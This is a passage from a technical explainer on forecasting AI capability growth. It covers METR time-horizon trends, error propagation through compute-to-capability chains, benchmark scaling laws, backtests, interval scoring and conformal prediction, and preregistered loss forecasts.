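The range across methods comes much closer to 1 than the confidence interval does, as in Moss's four trends. To explain the lower figure across all developers, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

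The choice of models also affects which curve fits. Mowshowitz notes that with only public models, a reader could argue for a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate. Including unreleased models makes that argument much harder to sustain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper also fitted well. A jump raises every later forecast by a fixed amount, whereas a steeper slope adds more each year. Over three years, slopes of 1.9 and 1.63 times the old one differ by 0.8 years of progress at the old rate.

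dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same underlying models. As with checkpoints from a single training run, counting them as independent points would make the interval too narrow.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can check only some of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

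The cause affects what happens next. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, growth can keep accelerating (p above 1). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. For the second link, a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments would block any large gain, but such a shortage could still take hold later. The loop could therefore make the growth rate rise for a while, but not indefinitely.

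Intervals fitted to data from before October 2025 don't account for any of this. METR's interval for the doubling time of horizons since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth rates from 0.81 to 1.22 times the central estimate. The horizon and Anthropic's index are different scales, so if the growth rate doubles on one, it need not double on the other. But if the horizon's growth rate did double, it would be far outside METR's range.

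To allow for a change, the forecaster has to put it in the model. One simple way is to multiply the future growth rate by an uncertain factor. Suppose the forecaster thinks the rate is as likely to rise as to fall, and is 95% sure that it will stay between half and twice the estimate. Starting from 131 days, the forecasts after two years are:

| Uncertainty included | 95% range for growth over two years |
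|---|---|
| Fitted rate only | 23-fold to 114-fold |
| Fitted rate and a possible change | 6.5-fold to 2,900-fold |

Almost all of the extra width comes from the forecaster's judgment about how much the rate might change, which can't be estimated from data collected before the change. Past changes give some guidance, such as the fall in METR's doubling time from about seven months to under four. So does direct evidence about the research process, which METR went to Anthropic to collect.

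Evaluators could detect a large change in the growth rate fairly quickly from new measurements. A doubling time of 131 days is 2.8 doublings a year. If that rate doubled, horizons would be 1.4 doublings above the old trend after six months, nearly three times the standard error of a horizon known to within a factor of two. If the rate rose by 20%, horizons would take almost two years to get one doubling above the old trend. Both calculations assume that evaluators can still measure the newest systems that precisely.

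## Combining the errors from compute to capability to date

A forecaster can extend a trend in time horizons without knowing what drives it, but can't use the trend alone to predict what would happen if companies bought chips faster or slower. That requires estimating how compute grows over time, how a loss or ability score improves with compute, and how benchmark success improves with the score. The forecast date is when success, or the time horizon, crosses a threshold. Each estimate has its own error, and the total error depends on how those errors are related.

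### Multiplying two uncertain slopes

The shortest useful chain has two links. Suppose the natural log of compute grows by g a year, and the log of the time horizon rises by k for each unit of log compute. The log horizon then grows by g·k a year. If the errors in g and k are independent, the variance of the product is

Var(gk) = k²σ_g² + g²σ_k² + σ_g²σ_k²

The last term is negligible when both errors are small. Dropping it and dividing by (gk)² leaves the rule that the squared percentage errors add.

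In this invented example, g is 1.386 ± 0.2 and k is 1.2 ± 0.2 (± one standard deviation). Compute therefore grows fourfold a year, and the horizon doubles every five months, reaching 147 times its starting level after three years. Errors of 14% in g and 17% in k combine to 22% in the horizon's growth rate. After three years, the standard deviation of the log horizon is 1.11, so the 95% range extends a factor of about 9 above and below the central estimate.

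If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance gains another term, 2ρ·g·k·σ_g·σ_k, and the range changes considerably:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of log horizon after three years | 95% range, either way | Standard deviation of crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.79 | factor of 4.7 | 6 months |
| 0 | 1.11 | factor of 9 | 8 months |
| +0.5 | 1.35 | factor of 14 | 10 months |

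The last column is for a threshold of 147 times today's horizon, which the central forecast reaches in three years. The waiting time is the log of the required growth divided by the growth rate, gk, so it has about the same percentage error as gk. A 22% error in gk therefore changes the three-year wait by about eight months.

Dividing by an uncertain rate also makes the range of dates lopsided. Drawing g and k at random many times, with no correlation between them, gives a 95% range of 2.0 to 5.0 years. Within that range, the threshold could come as much as one year early or two years late. The standard deviation is closer to nine months than eight.

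A common mistake is to combine the ends of the separate intervals. Multiplying the tops of the 95% intervals for g and k gives a horizon 33 times the central forecast. If the errors are independent, both slopes would be that high in only about 1 in 1,600 draws.

### Where the correlation comes from

The correlation can be negative if the forecaster estimates k by dividing the past growth of horizons by the past growth of compute. If the figure for compute growth is too high, k will be too low by about the same percentage, and the errors cancel when the forecaster multiplies the two. If all the error in g carried over into k this way, the correlation in the example would be −0.87 and the three-year standard deviation would fall to about 0.4. The chain would then add nothing to a direct fit of horizons against time.

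This cancellation applies only to errors in measuring past compute. Companies may not keep buying chips at the same rate, and k does not offset that uncertainty. The simulation should therefore use the past growth rate of compute to calculate k and a separate future growth rate to multiply by k.

Shared causes can make the correlation positive. An investment boom pays for chips and for researchers, whose better methods increase capability per unit of compute. AI itself could have a similar effect by speeding up research. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that at the current pace, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months, probably enough to make AI companies' research about twice as fast. From then on, k would depend on the horizon already reached.

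The assumed slopes also have to agree with past results. If compute grew fourfold a year, the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found implies a k of 0.88, while the 110 days reported in November 2026 implies 1.66. The example's 95% range for k, about 0.8 to 1.6, includes the first value but not the second. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, so a single k fitted across that change averages two different slopes.

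The fourfold growth in compute is also an assumption. With threefold growth, the central crossing date moves from 3.0 to 3.8 years away, and with fivefold growth it moves to 2.6. A forecaster who replaces the fourfold figure with a current estimate has to check that the estimate refers to the same kind of compute that k is based on. The compute used in the largest training run, for example, can grow at a different rate from the total capacity of all AI chips.

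Fitting k to raw compute also attributes to compute the gains from better algorithms that arrived in the same years. The chain would therefore predict no progress if compute stopped growing, even though algorithms could still improve.

### Simulating a longer chain

With more links, or with curved ones, the variance formula becomes unwieldy. Monte Carlo simulation avoids the algebra by running the whole chain thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters:

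1. Draw a growth rate for compute and calculate compute in each future month.
2. Draw a floor, coefficient and exponent for the loss law, all from the same bootstrap refit or posterior draw, and calculate the loss in each month.
3. Draw the parameters that convert loss into a benchmark score. If the same training runs supplied both fits, use the same resample for both.
4. If the threshold is a time horizon, draw the parameters that convert the score into human time.
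5. Record the first month in which the result crosses the threshold, or record that it never does.
6. Repeat several thousand times and take percentiles of the dates, with "never" sorted last.

Drawing parameters together matters most in step 2, because the floor and the exponent are so closely correlated that drawing them separately would produce many curves that miss the measured runs entirely.

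If a forecaster knows only the standard deviations and the correlation, two independent standard normal draws, z₁ and z₂, are enough:

g = 1.386 + 0.2·z₁

k = 1.2 + 0.2·(ρ·z₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·z₂)

Each simulated future should draw its growth rates once and keep them throughout. Drawing new values every year would let high and low years cancel, reducing the three-year standard deviation from 1.11 to 0.64. The simulation should include real year-to-year variation in addition to the error in the long-run rate.

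The futures that never reach the threshold also have to stay in the results. If 30% of all futures never reach it, the forecast has no 95% upper limit on the date. Taking percentiles only from the futures that do reach it would make the date look earlier and more certain.

### From loss to benchmark score

Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so a given error in loss changes the predicted score most in the middle of the curve. Suppose accuracy rises from 27% to 73% as the loss falls by 0.2, and the forecast is 50%. In the seven-run example, the 95% band for the loss at 10^24 FLOP was ±0.02 if the loss floor was known and about ±0.17 if it was fitted. The first band gives an accuracy between 45% and 55%, and the second between 15% and 85%, before counting any error in the S-shaped curve.

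Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested whether forecasters can skip the loss. At Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored the results on twelve benchmarks. Their direct law relates accuracy, Q, to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives a straight line, so the error formula for a fitted line applies.

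The two-step alternative first predicts the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, then converts this probability into accuracy with a straight line or a logistic curve. Krajewski and colleagues fitted every method to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Method | Average error on larger models | Variation explained in the fitted runs |
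|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% | 98.6% |
| Direct, with one change of slope | 2.7% | 99.3% |
| Two steps, straight line | 6.7% | 94.3% |
| Two steps, logistic curve | 6.4% | 97.4% |

They conclude that the second step amplifies errors from the first. That probably explains part of the gap, but the two-step methods also fitted the original runs less well on average, so a poor choice of curve could explain some of it too. The sizes of the errors are also uncertain. The paper's results for the direct law on individual benchmarks range from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13% on a programming test, and their average of 4.7% is hard to reconcile with 2.0%.

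Predicting capability from loss introduces error even when the loss is known exactly, as Hu and colleagues found when they put the true future loss into logistic curves.

The direct law assumes that accuracy eventually reaches 100%, so it has no equivalent of the loss floor. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 95%, so a forecast date for 97% is meaningless. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling, but estimating that ceiling from small runs is as hard as estimating a floor.

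A forecast near the ceiling can also look more precise than it is. If −ln Q is uncertain by about 20% either way, a forecast of 37% accuracy has a range of 29% to 44%, while a forecast of 90% has a range of only 88% to 92%. But with an exponent of 0.3, the compute needed to reach either score is uncertain by a factor of almost two.

Krajewski and colleagues do not provide calibrated prediction intervals, and they found that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, scored at chance on code and mathematics, so a law fitted to one mixture of training data may not hold for another.

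### Errors in the measured horizon

The example so far treats the horizon as exactly known. In March 2026, METR changed its own statistical choices one at a time to see how far the published horizons would move. The effects were largest for the newest systems:

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different sample of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | not stated |
| Other success curves | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
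| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | lower for most recent systems |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | about 30% lower (possibly 0–60%) | about 20% higher (possibly 0–50%) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | smaller change |

When a capable system fails some very short tasks, the fitted success curve becomes flatter, which raises the system's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

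METR also predicted each family of tasks from a fit to the others. A version that gave every AI system the same slope made the best predictions. METR's figures imply that this version puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

Recorded task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Among the longest tasks, these errors bias the recorded lengths upward, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those that METR overestimated. This makes the systems that solve them look more capable.

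To estimate the effect, METR added more noise of the same kind, measured how the horizons changed, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the uncorrected one. But this correction is itself an extrapolation, and among the simulated datasets with double the noise, the change in the horizon ranged from zero to a 150% increase.

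These corrections overlap, so multiplying them together exaggerates the total. Cuts of 35% for the curve, 36% for noise and 40% for public tasks would together reduce 12 hours to 3. But when METR applied the noise correction to private tasks only, the standard curve gave 5 hours 20 minutes, and two of the alternative curves gave slightly less. The noise correction also brought the curves' estimates much closer together. The lowest of these estimates are at the bottom of the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the modelling choices mostly move the estimate towards the lower end of that interval.

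The corrections hardly affect older systems, so they change the slope of the trend as well as its level. From GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, horizons doubled about every 141 days. With the noise-corrected figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 155 days. Over three years, the longer doubling time reduces predicted growth from about 220-fold to 130-fold.

*How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading systems of 2025 were improving. If the tasks are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, the measured success rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

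### From ability to human time

The time a task takes humans is only a proxy for how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the two separately, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Like Moss's model, theirs gives every system an ability and every task a difficulty, but it relates difficulty to the log of human time through f, the flexible curve that was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

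They tested the model on tasks it had not seen by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from a fit to the other four. The estimated improvement over a straight-line relationship was positive on all twelve accuracy scores. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons for those systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

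Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts add little information. If attempts were independent, a system would have passed or failed every attempt on about 60% of tasks, but it did so on 83%.

Their rescaled ability scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons, and match them better than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a measure of general ability than of how long the tasks that systems complete half the time take humans. A forecaster can extrapolate ability first and convert it to human time at the end, as in step 4 of the simulation.

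The error in the log horizon is then the error in ability divided by the slope of f. Suppose difficulty normally rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in human time, but by only 0.2 units in the flat region. An ability error of 0.1 units changes the horizon by a factor of 1.3 in the normal region and 3.2 in the flat one.

Forecasts of long horizons also have to extend f beyond the longest tasks METR had. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should continue for longer tasks. In the two-slope example, the gain in ability that produces 147-fold growth on the old slope would produce about 21,600-fold growth if the curve were half as steep over the whole forecast, and only 12-fold if it were twice as steep. Both results are outside the 95% range from the errors in g and k.

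### From benchmarks to real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success, one on video understanding and the other on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If time predicts success poorly, a horizon in hours is weak evidence of which jobs a system can do.

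AI companies have begun to publish data on their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group had needed a human to intervene at least once. The company also announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that, under human direction, can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's horizons instead measure what AI does alone.

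OpenAI followed this in November with estimates of success without human help, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough check is to draw METR's success curve through the midpoints of the two groups on a log scale. The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes.

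The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. If October's success rate on the 2-to-4-hour tasks were 44% or 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 9 or 26 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between 1.8 and 2.6 hours.

Naam compares internal horizons with benchmarks at 80% success, where the gap is widest. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. When Naam instead uses an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best system available on September 1, the ratios become 133 and 177, which imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The choice of system therefore changes the gap by a factor of about four.

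The success rate also matters. At 50%, METR's benchmark horizon of about a work week is 18 times the rough figure of 2.2 hours. The slow growth that Naam found at OpenAI also appears in the rough 80% figures, but at 50% growth was only moderately slower than on the benchmark, where the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

Naam's critics have objected that the benchmark index behind the extrapolation may be unsuitable, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some workplace tasks may be impossible. The third objection could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the rough 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 34 minutes instead of 16. If more than 20% were impossible, no system could reach 80% on the full set.

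The growth in OpenAI's figures is uncertain too, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, increasing the share of monitoring from 20% to 60% would raise overall success from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. This increase is almost as large as the rise from 23% to 46%.

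Other companies measure different things, so a forecaster can't average the results into one estimate of the gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

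A chain can still include the gap as an uncertain factor. Suppose benchmark horizons are about 30 times workplace horizons, with a 95% range of 10 to 100. In the two-slope example, the workplace horizon then takes 5.1 years to reach the threshold that the benchmark horizon reaches in three, with a 95% range of about 3.4 to 8.6 years. Most of the extra width comes from extrapolating an uncertain growth rate over a longer period. Doubling the gap would add only five months to the central estimate. If the gap also widened by a factor of 1.5 every year, the central estimate would rise to 6.7 years, because the widening slows the growth of the workplace horizon.

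## Testing intervals against results the fit never saw

Every interval so far depends on assumptions about the noise, the formula or the future. A forecaster can test these assumptions together by comparing the interval with a result that wasn't used to make it. New results can take months or years to arrive, so forecasters also run backtests, in which they hide part of the existing data and try to predict it.

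### Hiding the largest runs or the latest dates

A backtest has five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff, and remove every training run above that compute or every AI system released after that date.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on the remaining data, including the choice of formula and any removal of outliers.
3. Forecast each hidden result with a prediction interval.
4. Record whether the result falls inside the interval, and how far it lies from the fitted data.
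5. Move the cutoff, repeat, and compare short extrapolations with long ones.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer chooses a formula because it predicts the largest runs well, then leaves those runs out of the fit and tests the formula on them. Those runs have already influenced the forecast through the choice of formula, so the test will make the forecast look more accurate than it is.

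For trends over time, Chowell and colleagues fit a fixed number of data points in a rolling window that moves forward one step at a time. Plotting the estimates from successive windows shows whether the parameters drift. They also score the fit to past data separately from the forecast. In their mpox example, the 95% intervals contained all 32 weeks of data used in the fit, but this does not show whether the forecast interval for week 33 would contain the observed value.

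Lowering the compute limit on the runs used in a fit shows how quickly forecasts get worse with distance. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later training stage of the Delphi models, lets readers set this limit and see the resulting predictions at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. The predictions get worse when the limit drops to 2×10^20 FLOP, and below that the fit collapses.

A backtest can extrapolate as far as the real forecast only by fitting a narrower range of compute. If a developer has runs from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and wants to predict one at 10^25, a thousandfold backtest can use only the runs below 10^19 for the fit. Those runs cover one decade of compute instead of four, so their slope is much less certain. The backtest could therefore fail even if the real forecast would succeed, and it can't detect a bend in the trend above 10^22.

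METR's original trend allows a rough backtest over the 19 months from o3's release to November 2026. Its doubling time of 207 days predicts 2.8 doublings for that period, and the interval of 166 to 240 days gives a range of 2.4 to 3.5. The actual growth was 4.3 doublings, well outside that range. But the range includes only uncertainty in the growth rate. If the time horizons at the start and end of the period are each known to within a factor of two, and their errors are independent, a 95% prediction interval runs from 1.3 to 4.3 doublings, which puts the actual growth at the upper edge.

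### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Coverage is the fraction of results that fall inside their forecast intervals. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain 12 of 20 results, coverage is 60%, so the intervals are probably too narrow. But a forecaster could easily reach 80% coverage without providing any useful information, by making four absurdly wide intervals for every absurdly narrow one.

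Epidemic forecasters therefore also use the weighted interval score, which penalises both width and misses. For an interval from l to u that is supposed to contain a share 1 − α of results, the score for an outcome y is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·(distance of y outside the interval)

The last term is zero if y is inside. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of a miss adds 10 to the score. With K intervals and a median m, Chowell and colleagues combine the scores as

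WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2)·ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. This is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they really believe.

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters both expect a time horizon to grow by 3 doublings. One gives an 80% interval of 2.5 to 3.5 doublings, and the other gives 1.5 to 4.5.

| Actual growth | Score of narrow forecast | Score of wide forecast |
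|---|---|---|
| 3.2 doublings | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 4.2 doublings | 0.93 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the narrow interval misses the result by 0.7. Its interval score is 1 + 10 × 0.7 = 8, and the combined score is (½ × 1.2 + 0.1 × 8)/1.5 = 0.93. The center of the wide forecast is just as far from the result, but there is no penalty for a miss because its interval contains the result.

As with fitting a curve to time horizons, working in hours instead of doublings would let the longest horizons determine nearly the whole result.

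### Conformal intervals

Backtests of loss laws can reveal serious overconfidence. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated data resembling the Pythia series of language models and extrapolated ordinary least-squares fits to held-out scales. The nominal 95% intervals had a joint coverage of only 61% at those scales.

Part of that shortfall could come from how they measured coverage. If "joint" coverage means that the results at every held-out scale must fall inside their intervals, even correct 95% intervals will achieve it less than 95% of the time. With five scales and independent errors, joint coverage would be 77%. Errors in an extrapolated line are far from independent, though, so joint coverage for correct intervals should be closer to 95%.

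Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also conclude that least-squares intervals are too narrow whenever the extrapolation distance exceeds the size of the residuals, but this can't be true of every such interval. If the true relationship is a straight line and the noise is normal, the exact prediction interval has the right coverage at any distance. When an interval is too narrow, the cause has to be a fitted curve of the wrong shape, a different kind of noise, or a source of error that the interval leaves out.

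Their remedy is split conformal prediction, which takes the width of the interval from the law's actual errors:

1. Divide the runs into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the law to the fitting set only.
3. Predict each calibration run and record the absolute difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses.
4. Sort these n errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
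5. Extend the interval by that error above and below the new forecast.

With nine calibration runs and a 90% target, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the largest error sets the width. If that error is 3.1% and the predicted loss is 2.20, the interval is 2.13 to 2.27. With eight runs, the position is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight errors, so no finite interval has the 90% guarantee. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration runs.

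The guarantee holds if the new run's error is exchangeable with the nine calibration errors, meaning that any ordering of the ten is equally likely. The new error then has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the run's result falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the scaling law or the noise. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's simulation, intervals with a 90% target had joint coverage of 89.7%.

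Extrapolation can break exchangeability because errors tend to grow with distance from the fitted runs. Suppose the developer fits the seven pilot runs from the earlier examples with a known floor, then calibrates with many more runs from the same range, 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP. The 90% conformal interval is about ±3.7% of the excess loss, and in this simple version its width is the same at every target.

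| Target (FLOP) | Approximate coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 10^18 to 10^21 | 90% |
| 10^22 | 81% |
| 10^24 | 64% |
| 10^27 | 45% |

The true curve in this example is exactly a power law, so the loss of coverage comes entirely from the uncertain slope. If the true curve bent, coverage would fall further.

The developer can divide each calibration error by the standard error that the line formula gives for that run, rank the ratios, and multiply the ratio at the chosen rank by the standard error at the target. The interval then widens with distance, which roughly restores the coverage here, although the method still assumes a straight line.

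A developer could relax that assumption by calibrating over the same distance as the forecast. They would fit small runs, predict runs a thousand times larger, and use the errors in those predictions to set the interval for a further thousandfold extrapolation. But a 90% interval needs nine large runs, and repeating one run with different random seeds doesn't supply them, because the repeats all share the same error in the extrapolated line. Even with nine suitable runs, the guarantee would hold only if the law's errors were no larger over the next thousandfold step than over the last.

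### The Delphi forecast

Marin, the open project that built the Delphi suite, tested a forecast on real models and published it before knowing the result. It used small runs to predict the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on about 600 billion tokens with 10^23 FLOP. The small runs used 300 times less compute, and the prediction was within 0.2% of the measured loss. The team's own report, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (Held and the Marin Community, 2026), gives the recipe and the fit.

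Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the wide envelopes of near-optimal fits comes from the units. Mlodozeniec and Frei, who included Delphi among their four datasets, found that forecasts from equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in compute. In the seven-run example, where the loss at 10^24 FLOP is 2.21, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the loss by about 3%, and a 146-fold difference by about 5%. Even a 0.2% error in the loss is equivalent to an error of about 15% in compute.

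An envelope of a few percent can easily contain a forecast that turns out to be right. The envelope is the range of forecasts that the same runs would have allowed, and the team picked one by choosing a formula and a fitting method. One correct forecast does not show that the data ruled out the others.

The result is still evidence that Delphi's forecast was more precise than the seven-run example. With a fitted floor, that example has a standard error of about 0.06 in the loss at 10^24 FLOP, so its forecast would land within 0.2% of the true loss only about 6% of the time, compared with about 60% for a method with a standard error of 0.005. A forecast that close is therefore roughly ten times as likely to come from the more precise method if the two methods were equally likely beforehand.

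Marin's training recipe probably explains much of this precision. Every run uses the same kind of network and the same optimizer, and one set of rules determines the model size, learning rate and other settings from the compute budget. The learning rate changes with the length of training according to a fixed formula. These rules make it less likely that badly tuned small runs tilt the fitted line, or that the large run follows a different scaling law. The team also published its forecast in advance, so it could not choose the fitting formula after seeing the result.

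A forecast of another company's next model has none of these protections. The company may change its data, architecture or optimizer, and outsiders usually don't know its compute budget. The recipe is also designed to reach the lowest loss for a given compute budget, so the 0.2% figure does not apply when developers train a smaller model for longer so that it is cheaper to run.

Marin later made a second forecast, for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The run reached a lower loss, which is better for the developer but still a forecast error. A single number without an interval can't be scored for coverage.

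Delphi's loss was also much easier to predict than its benchmark results. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) backtested forecasts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model solved 25.9% of them. A standard accuracy law fitted to runs of up to 10^20 FLOP predicted 13 percentage points less, and including runs of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. When fitted to only the three smallest models, the standard law predicted too high a score.

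Moving a hundred times closer to the target barely helped because the models score near zero on GSM8K below about 10^22 FLOP, so their accuracy shows almost no trend. Van Adrichem and colleagues made the problems easier by giving models part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence each word. They fitted accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero to forecast unaided accuracy. With runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, one version came within 3 points of the actual accuracy. Across their model families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. But they already had the results they were predicting, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

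### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

For capability over time, the closest equivalent to Marin's test is a dated forecast with stated percentiles. On January 14, 2026, Cotra made such a forecast for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring the longest horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the median to 24 because growth might have sped up. The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. Over the 13 months from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of the year, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 18 hours, 165 days gives 26, and 131 days gives 40.

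By March, after METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, the system had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

Faisal reports that in November, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a work week, which falls between Cotra's two forecasts. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon equals the 80th percentile of the January forecast, so whether it falls inside the interval depends on rounding. It is 0.7 doublings above the January median and 1.3 doublings below the 100 hours in the March revision. The January median was therefore closer, although a longer horizon could still appear before December 31.

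The outcome is uncertain too, partly because Kinniment and colleagues used a newer set of tasks than the one Cotra had in mind. Applying the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for errors in human times turns 40 hours into a range of 17 to 92, and the score of Cotra's January forecast depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies:

| True horizon | Position in the forecast | Weighted interval score (doublings) |
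|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | below the median, inside the interval | 0.34 |
| 40 hours | at the 80th percentile | 0.43 |
| 92 hours | far above the interval | 1.64 |

When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on its enlarged task suite, most of the new estimates fell inside the old confidence intervals. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a 95% interval would contain a second, equally precise estimate about 83% of the time even if the two suites had no tasks in common. They shared most of their tasks, which makes agreement more likely.

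A forecaster can avoid some disputes by naming in advance the task suite, the success rate and the organisation that will do the measuring. Longer horizons may still be hard to interpret. Cotra argues that a month of work often splits into pieces that several people or AI systems could do in parallel, so a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on much longer projects. She expects splitting the work to succeed only partly, because people on a project also rely on an understanding of the whole. A forecast of a 1,000-hour horizon would need a rule for which projects count as one task.

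### Judging calibration and widening intervals

One outcome provides very little evidence about calibration. Suppose one forecaster's 60% intervals contain 60% of outcomes, and another's contain only 40%. A single hit or miss favours one forecaster over the other by only 1.5 to 1. Cotra's forecast is even less informative, because the outcome fell on the edge of the interval and is not clearly a hit or a miss.

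Twenty independent forecasts can help show whether 95% intervals are too narrow. The chance that 17 or fewer of the 20 results fall inside their intervals is about 8% if the true coverage is 95%, but 79% if it is 80%. However, twenty forecasts from one fitted trend are far from independent. If the trend speeds up, most of them will miss together. Overlapping windows in a backtest have the same problem.

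Forecasters can use their past errors to adjust new intervals. For each past forecast, they divide the distance between the outcome and the median by the half-width of the interval, measuring both on a log scale. A ratio above 1 means the outcome fell outside the interval. Suppose nine past forecasts had ratios of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1. For 80% coverage, the conformal rule uses the eighth smallest ratio, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the next interval should be 1.5 times as wide on the log scale. For 90% coverage, it should be 2.1 times as wide. If the original interval was a factor of 2 either way, making it 1.5 times as wide gives a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

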